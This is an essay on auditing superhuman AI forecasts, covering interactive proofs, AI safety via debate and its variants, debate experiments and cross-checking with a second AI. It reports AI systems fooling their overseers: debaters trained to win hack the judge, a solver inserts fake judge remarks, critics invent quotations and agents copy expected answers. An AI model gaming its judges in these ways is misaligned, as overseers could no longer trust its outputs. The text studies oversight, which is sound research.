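Computer scientists have designed protocols that let a weak party check a much stronger one that may be lying. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied this idea to machine learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that the aim is to verify the result of training without repeating the training.

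In these protocols, a powerful learner offers a rule and claims that it is nearly as accurate as the best rule in an agreed class. The verifier has some examples too, but usually fewer, or of a kind that is easier to get. The verifier will very probably end up with a nearly optimal rule if the learner is honest, and will very probably not accept a bad one however the learner cheats.

Suppose, for example, that every rule in the class predicts that firms below a certain size will hire after a tax cut and larger firms won't. A company proposes a cutoff of 20 employees and admits that this rule is wrong about 30% of firms, made up of 15% that are smaller and didn't hire and 15% that are larger and did. Any higher cutoff would still be wrong about the first group, and any lower one would still be wrong about the second. Every possible cutoff is therefore wrong about at least 15% of firms, so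 the company's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. The auditor only has to confirm the two percentages and doesn't need to try any other cutoff. A random sample of about 900 firms is enough to estimate each percentage to within 3 percentage points.

More elaborate protocols can verify that a rule is almost as good as the best in its class. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this verification takes far fewer examples than learning the rule for some classes, but nearly as many for others.

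The verifier draws the examples at random from a fixed source, and the guarantee covers the rule's accuracy only on further cases from that source. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) separates "distribution-specific" protocols, which assume a known mix of inputs such as firm sizes, from "distribution-free" ones, which work for any source. Even a distribution-free protocol gives no guarantee if the source changes after the check.

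Next year's firms will face different interest rates and competitors, and perhaps a permanent tax cut where earlier cuts were temporary. An auditor can't sample decisions those firms haven't made yet. The protocol can catch a company that lies about past data, but applying its result to next year requires the comparability assumption that failed in Riverside. A one-off event, such as the outbreak of a particular war, has no similar examples to sample. The protocols suit decisions that recur thousands of times under stable conditions, such as which tax returns to inspect, but an ordinary track record would also build up quickly for those decisions.

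## Debate between AIs before a weaker judge

An auditor who can't find flaws in a forecast could have another AI look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue before a human judge who knows less than either of them. Each AI gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Because an AI wins only if the other loses, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

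The proposal's premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false claim has to fit everything the judge can check and an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and support it with an analogy to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on to the end and count the score.

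Debate was designed mainly as a way to train AIs. After training, an AI could answer without a debate because it had learned to give answers that survive a challenge. An auditor would instead hold a debate about a particular forecast before the government acted on it. If one company supplied both AIs, the auditor would also have to confirm that the challenger was trying to win.

### Narrowing a claim until the judge can check it

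Suppose an AI says that the payroll records of a million firms add up to 10 million jobs, and a challenger says the total is wrong. The judge can't add up a million records, so the first AI must state a total for each half of them. If the overall total is wrong, then either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one half is wrong too. The challenger picks a half it says is wrong, the first AI splits that half again, and after 20 rounds a single record is left (2²⁰ is about a million). The judge compares that record with the first AI's figure for it. If the first AI gave correct totals throughout, it will pass this check whichever halves the challenger picks.

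Irving and colleagues proved that when both AIs debate optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A judge is polynomial-time if the number of steps in the judging procedure grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, a judge who hears only one AI can decide far fewer problems, because the AI's answer must come with a proof short enough for the judge to check.

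The proof depends on the alternating turns. The first debater can force a win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

which means that there is an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a further statement x₃, and so on, after which the judge's rule H answers "yes" to question q. Every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially.

Optimal play means that neither AI ever misses a winning reply, which could take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AIs to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning, though it calls it tempting to conclude that people could supervise any AI that solves PSPACE problems. Developers have to train their debaters, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training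 will produce good ones.

### A debate about a carbon price

Suppose a government asks an AI how a carbon price would affect the economy. The forecaster answers that output in 2040 would be 3% lower than without it, and a challenger says this is too much. The debate might go as follows:

1. The forecaster divides the 3% into 2 points from heavy industry, 0.6 from transport and 0.4 from everything else.
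2. The challenger disputes only the 2 points.
3. The forecaster explains that heavy industry produces 10% of output and will shrink by 20%, which makes 2 points.
4. The challenger accepts the 20% but says that heavy industry produces only 4% of output, and that the 10% is decades out of date.
5. The judge looks up the series in the national accounts and finds 4%.

The challenger wins, so heavy industry's contribution falls to 0.8 points and the forecast to 1.8%. The judge didn't have to know any economics or wait until 2040. An AI challenger might also have found the faulty Uzbek figures in the Potsdam climate study by searching the whole dataset and showing the judge one line of it. But the debate doesn't establish that 1.8% is right. Both AIs accepted that heavy industry would shrink by 20%, so the judge never examined that claim.

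Now suppose the national accounts confirm the 10%, and the challenger disputes the 20% instead. The forecaster explains that heavy industry will shrink by 5% if the country's trading partners adopt a similar carbon price and by 25% if they don't, because production will move abroad. It gives a 25% chance that they will:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%.

The challenger accepts all of this except the 25% chance, which it puts at 75%. Heavy industry would then shrink by 10%, and the overall forecast would be 2% instead of 3%. The judge can look up the partners' laws, election dates and past promises, but not the probability. To settle the debate, the judge would have to forecast foreign politics, which is the kind of task the government wanted the AI for. Irving and colleagues give the simplest case of this problem, in which two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads because nobody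 ever reveals the coin.

They reply that the judge should reward an AI that admits ignorance and can defend the admission. In this case the AIs could agree on two conditional forecasts, a loss of 1.5% if the partners follow and 3.5% if they don't. A minister would learn what the forecast depends on, much as Ackerman and Munitz used switches to show that FUND's low estimate depended on crops. But Irving and colleagues also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. That danger is greater for forecasts than for most questions, because almost every forecast depends on some judgement of likelihood.

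### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate can fail even when the judge is able to check every step. Suppose the forecaster's argument is a chain of 100 independent steps, all of them necessary and each 99% likely to be right. The whole chain holds with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so it probably contains a mistake. The challenger knows this but has no idea where the mistake is. Whichever step it picks, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times in 100, and the forecaster will win.

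The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. If each step were 99.99% likely to be correct, the whole chain could have a 99% chance of holding, and a dishonest challenger could still insist that it must contain a mistake. In both debates, the judge would see a long argument, a vague objection and a sound step.

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that human debaters could often construct arguments for false conclusions in which neither side knew where the error was. They called these arguments obfuscated. To defend a false conclusion, the dishonest debater picks a claim with a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both that it is true and that it implies the conclusion. One of the two assertions must be false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion the same way, so after ten rounds one false statement is hidden among 1,024.

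Barnes and Christiano think debate has a more fundamental problem than trickery. People and AIs know some things through step-by-step reasoning and others through patterns learned from experience, and debate is suited to checking the reasoning. An expert may be right to be 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. A forecaster that draws a 7% estimate from 212 sources probably relies heavily on learned patterns. To defend the estimate in a debate, it might have to construct an argument it didn't use to reach the estimate, and it might not know where that argument is weak.

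They accept that a judge can still trust large arguments that would fail only if they contained many flaws. In a discussion of later work, Barnes suggested that obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct in practice, and that the honest debaters in the experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with hidden flaws by making the first AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. A second AI reads everything and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest AI needs little more computing power than the work itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, provided the answer isn't too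 sensitive to small changes in those judgements. Each AI can also question copies of the other that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent.

One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The first AI leaves out a study and states a 75% chance that a person would call the study's method clearly flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if about three-quarters of them agree that the method is clearly flawed.

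This works well for questions where human judgement is the best available standard. It works much less well for estimating the chance that trading partners will adopt a carbon price, because a poll would reward the AI for predicting what the raters think. A superhuman forecaster could be marked down for a correct forecast because it had noticed something the raters missed.

The sensitivity condition requires that if the probability behind every human judgement shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points. In the chain of 100 steps, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the chain needs roughly 4,000 times as many as an argument with a K of 1. Even for a K of 1, the constants printed in the paper imply about 20 million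 ratings of the disputed step, although the researchers' computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how many to budget for.

The method also requires a complete argument that people could check, which a forecaster may be unable to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

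### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a design in which the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The forecaster, called the prover, divides its claim into parts.
2. The challenger, called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. The forecaster picks a part whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
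4. The two AIs repeat the process with that part as the new claim, until they reach one that a human judge can decide.

In each round, the forecaster gains if the challenger's new probabilities contradict the challenger's earlier one in the direction the forecaster predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. For the chain of 100 steps, the challenger can assign 99% to each step and 37% to the conclusion. The forecaster then has to find a step for which 99% is wrong. It can't do this if it doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it no longer benefits from a flaw hidden from both sides.

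The same rule can defeat a true argument that depends on every step, because small doubts about many steps add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The honest forecaster therefore needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the forecaster concludes that most studies support it. Seventeen of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. On average at most 66ε of them are wrong, so the chance that 17 or more are wrong is at most 66ε/17, or about 4ε.

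| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 1 | 50 |
| Chain of 100 necessary steps | 1 | 100 |

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that an honest forecaster can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part. They have corrected an error in how the original version of their main theorem defined stability. They also prove that an honest challenger can hold down a dishonest forecaster's average reward, even when the argument is unstable. They describe the computing power this takes as comparable to the forecaster's, but their bound grows about eightfold with each additional part in a split, so the forecaster must split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

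An unstable argument therefore tends to lose whether or not it is true, so some correct forecasts would fail the audit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and say people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is a good rule for economics. The Potsdam forecast shrank by two-thirds when Hsiang's team removed one country, and a government would have been right to hesitate.

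In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, Barnes objected that it doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments, because it excludes arguments that need every step to be right. Irving largely agreed. The proposal's guarantee also covers average results over many questions, whereas an auditor has to judge a single forecast.

### How many judgements debate needs

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a guarantee for each individual question. Their challenger may dispute one part of the forecaster's argument or object that the argument is too sensitive. If that objection is correct, the forecaster loses. Suppose the forecaster says that 66 of 99 studies support its claim when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 are then false examples, so a challenger who picks one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding one. If the forecaster claims only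 50 of 99, there may be just one false example, which a random pick would probably miss, so the challenger objects that the argument is too sensitive.

The search becomes harder when the forecaster has to defend each part with further parts. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false part, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of reaching one. If every claim had 99 parts, there would be around 970,000 to check without debate. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no design can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for answers.

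*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose one AI writes out a calculation with a billion simple steps and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge reads 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step (2³⁰ is about a billion), one gives its result and two give its inputs. The paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also wouldn't help with the carbon price, where the judge can easily read the disputed step but has difficulty deciding whether 25% is right.

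### What forecasts add to the difficulty

Theories of debate generally assume that one of the two answers is wrong. But one honest forecaster may give a 30% chance that the trading partners will adopt a carbon price and another 40%, without either making a mistake that anyone could demonstrate. A judge who has to name a winner may then choose the better speaker.

Naming a winner can also reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If the judge prefers whichever debater's probability was closer to the truth, then 98% of the time a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98%. They propose a proper scoring rule, under which the overconfident debater loses far more when the claim is false than it gains when the claim is true. But nobody can apply the rule without knowing whether the claim was true, and nobody will know that about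 the trading partners in time. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award partial scores, which would reduce the incentive to gamble on a misleading argument but would not show which probability was better.

Small disagreements often don't matter, though. In the carbon price example, a 30% chance implies a loss of 2.9% of output and a 40% chance implies a loss of 2.7%. An audit is meant to find errors that would change a decision, so the judge could leave this disagreement unresolved. But the judge would still need to resolve a dispute over whether the yearly risk of a financial crisis is 1% or 3%, because that difference could change a decision.

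Forecasters also have to weigh evidence, and they can go wrong even when all of it is true. Suppose the odds of a law passing start at 1 to 9, or 10%, and a forecaster doubles them for each of three newspaper reports. The odds become 8 to 9, or 47%. If all three reports repeat the same anonymous source, the forecaster should double the odds only once, to 2 to 9, or 18%. A judge who looked up any one of the reports would miss this error, because the forecaster described each report accurately.

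If several pieces of evidence share a source, a challenger can point that out. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater dispute whether a set of claims supports the conclusion, as well as whether each claim is true. However, Brown-Cohen and Irving's proof that stable arguments exist requires enough independent evidence, and they leave open whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

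Finally, both AIs may make the same error. In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, Irving said that the challenger needs to know what the forecaster knows, since a stronger or very different forecaster could make arguments the challenger can't answer. A copy of the forecaster meets this requirement best, but it probably makes the same errors. An auditor who uses a different AI to avoid those errors may weaken the guarantee.

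The judge may share the error too. Irving called systematic human bias a big issue, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the things debate still needs. There is some evidence that debate can help people overcome their mistakes, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) indicates. But debate can correct a mistake only if one of the AIs disputes it. If both believe that heavy industry will shrink by 20%, neither will ask the judge to check that forecast.

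## What debate experiments have found

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge chooses correctly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer, often a wrong one that the researchers assigned. If debate works, judges should choose correctly more often after hearing two sides than after hearing one or none.

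### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly help others answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with AI debaters. Two AIs read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from near chance to 76%, and human judges reached 88% after a debate.

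When the judge cannot see the source text, the honest debater has an unusual advantage because it can quote the sentence that settles the question. The judge of a superhuman forecast may have read every source and still be unable to weigh them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that situation by also testing mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge saw everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy by less on these questions than on hidden-text questions, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could also make the judge less accurate, particularly when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

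### How often human judges get it right

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a debate study that used human judges and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each participant chose between the two statements, read one debate and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

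The study had 507 participants in five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although those judges could question the consultant.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is a poor result on a choice between two answers. Ninety-two people guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Suppose a finance ministry used such judges to audit 1,000 forecasts, 100 of them seriously wrong, and the judges reached the right verdict 57.6% of the time on good and bad forecasts alike. They would reject 58 of the bad forecasts, but also 382 of the 900 good ones. Of the 561 they approved, 42 would be bad, so the audit would lower the chance of a serious error from 10% to 7.6%.

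Combining judges helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. If each judge independently had a 57.6% chance of being right about every forecast, a majority vote of about 115 judges would be right 95% of the time. But people often share misconceptions, which a larger panel would not correct.

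How much judges benefit from debate also depends on their prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate made human judges 10% more accurate overall than consultancy did. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2%, while sceptical judges, who had initially misjudged the claims, gained only 4.7%. This is discouraging for policy forecasts, because a minister who has campaigned for a tax cut may be the person who most needs correcting.

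Replacing human judges with weaker AIs doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that adopted human-like personas, which were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

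### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. A strong AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike most earlier debaters, the solver and critic did not have to defend positions they thought were false.

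The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
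| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Since the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and emphasises that the judge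 has to be above a certain level of ability.

Where debate worked, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers, the most dangerous mistake for an auditor. That error rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. An auditor might therefore get most of the value of a debate from one independent critique.

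These judges were only moderately weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the stronger AI improved. A superhuman forecaster would be far more capable than its auditor.

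### Training debaters to win

In those experiments, nobody had trained the critic to win. Such training rewards each debater for whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training a model to debate against itself made judges more accurate on questions about a text they could not see. The results from 2026, on mathematics problems the judge could see, are less reassuring.

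In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve competition problems and to criticise the solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and a weaker judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's answers still became more accurate throughout training. A developer who only wants a better solver might accept that outcome, but an auditor couldn't, because the audit consists of the judge's verdict. The published curves come from a single run of each method, though the researchers say their other experiments were consistent with them.

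*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports more success at Google DeepMind, with harder problems and more capable models. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed almost half the gap in peak accuracy.

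This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also found that extra rounds made judges harder to exploit. A single critique may therefore be enough if the critic is honest but risky if it argues to win.

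In another experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the true answers to train only the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic. An auditor's AI could likewise detect that a forecast is wrong but fail to persuade the minister.

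### When does persuasion follow the truth?

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such persuasive skill would matter little in a debate if equal skill on both sides cancelled out. It could even help judges, who reached more accurate answers in Khan and colleagues' experiments when the debaters were more persuasive.

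An AI debater may argue one side better for reasons other than its truth, such as already believing it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this effect of belief on subjective questions, where no answer was correct. The effect helps an honest debater whose beliefs are accurate. But if both AIs had learned the Potsdam study's original estimate of climate damage in training, the one defending it would probably argue better than the one attacking it.

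*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured how much presentation affects verdicts. The researchers wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits and asked 369 people to decide who was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The researchers gave the trick to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

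If an effect of that size carried over to Carro and colleagues' debates, it would cancel their judges' 7.6-point lead over chance. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average piece of rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. On the other hand, nobody had trained their debaters to manipulate people or tailored the tricks to individual judges.

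The order of speaking may matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. But the order was fixed for each story, and there were only four stories, so differences between the plots may explain some of this effect.

Judges who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, since careful readers may both notice physical evidence and judge well. But it fits the other experiments, where judges most reliably chose the honest side when it could show them something decisive, such as a sentence from the hidden story or an input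 that made a program fail.

### Debates about forecasts

There seems to be no published experiment in which AIs debate a forecast and a judge decides between them. In the nearest studies, several AIs compare and revise their forecasts, with no judge and no assigned sides.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three models forecast each of 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When the three were different models with the same background information, their average logarithmic penalty fell from 0.501 to 0.481, equivalent to raising the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Three copies of the same model didn't improve. The improvement for different models is tentative because it was the only significant result among four comparisons and the researchers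 did not correct for multiple tests.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains from giving each AI different evidence. The researchers collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 Polymarket questions. When a question had 30, all three AIs saw the same 15 and each got another five that the others didn't see. After the AIs exchanged reasons, their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, 12% to 18% better than the strongest alternatives. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the AIs had the same evidence. As in the hidden-text debates, discussion helped mainly by passing on information, so it would help much less if the forecaster already had all of its challenger's information.

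The results on code and reading questions may not carry over to forecasts. A critic can immediately show the judge an input on which a wrong program fails, but has no comparable way to show that a 25% chance of trading partners adopting a carbon price is wrong. Judges of code also choose between "correct" and "incorrect", whereas a forecast of 30% can be slightly too low. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. That check takes an afternoon for code but requires hundreds of resolved questions for forecasts.

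Researchers could partly avoid the wait by planting errors. They could give an AI forecaster a data file with a known fault, such as the Uzbek currency error, and a second copy of the forecaster the correct file. If the two forecasts differed enough to change a decision, the first would contain an error that matters, whatever happened later. The researchers would then randomly assign judges to see a forecast alone, with a consultant's defence, with a single critique or with a full debate. Some of the challengers should be trained to win by any means, to test whether they can talk judges into rejecting sound forecasts.

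The experiment would mainly measure how many planted errors the judges caught and how many sound forecasts they rejected. It would need about 360 faulty forecasts in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% at the usual significance threshold. Judges could also state their own probabilities, which researchers would score once the outcomes were known. That would test whether debate improves judgements of likelihood as well as the detection of bad data, but it would take as long as building any other track record.

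Such an experiment could use ordinary people as judges and superforecasters to check their verdicts, which would imitate the gap between a minister and a better forecaster. Because the researchers would have thought of the planted errors themselves, a high catch rate would be good evidence that debate can expose another mistake like the Uzbekistan one, but weaker evidence that it can expose a mistake no human forecaster would recognise.

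## Using a second AI as the outside team

No human team can reconstruct a superhuman forecaster's forecasts, but another company's AI might be able to. An auditor could give this second AI the same question, let it make its own forecast, and then compare the two forecasts. At a few dollars per forecast, this would cost far less than hiring a second team of economists. The second AI would have to be good enough to do the work, and its mistakes would have to differ from the first AI's.

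### How well AI replicates human research

AI already does some of the work of outside replicators. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and the rest had an AI do the checking with minimal guidance. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did much better than the AI-led teams.

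The human-only teams also found the most major errors. Brodeur and colleagues report that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. The AI-led teams were weakest at stress tests. They trailed the others by 25 percentage points in proposing a thorough set and by 33 points in carrying one out.

AI agents have since become good at rerunning code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks using the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and completed every task for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8%. Nearly all the tasks came from code that had already given identical results in three manual runs, so the scores don't show whether the agents would notice a mistake in the code, such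 as the faulty loop in Feldstein's program.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten as impossible. When the agents also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% of them and Codex 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. An auditor should therefore hide the first AI's forecast from the second AI until the second has committed to its own.

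### What agreement is worth

Two forecasts that agree are good evidence only if the forecasters tend to make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are right on average, each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average forecast then has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

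m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the group can never be worth more than 1/r independent forecasters, which is 2 here. If each forecaster typically misses by 30,000 jobs, the average of ten independent forecasts would miss by about 9,500, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would miss by about 22,000. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood also provide less information than the same number of people chosen independently.

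The formula doesn't account for a bias that is the same on every question. If all ten forecasters always guess 20,000 jobs too high, their errors could be uncorrelated, and their average would still be 20,000 too high.

### How often AIs make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

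Newer systems also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AIs to judge which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Gemini models raised the total only to 1.9. Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference, as the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

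Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the total, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. A mistake in the answer key would look like a shared error in any of these tests, so they may somewhat overstate how often models fail together.

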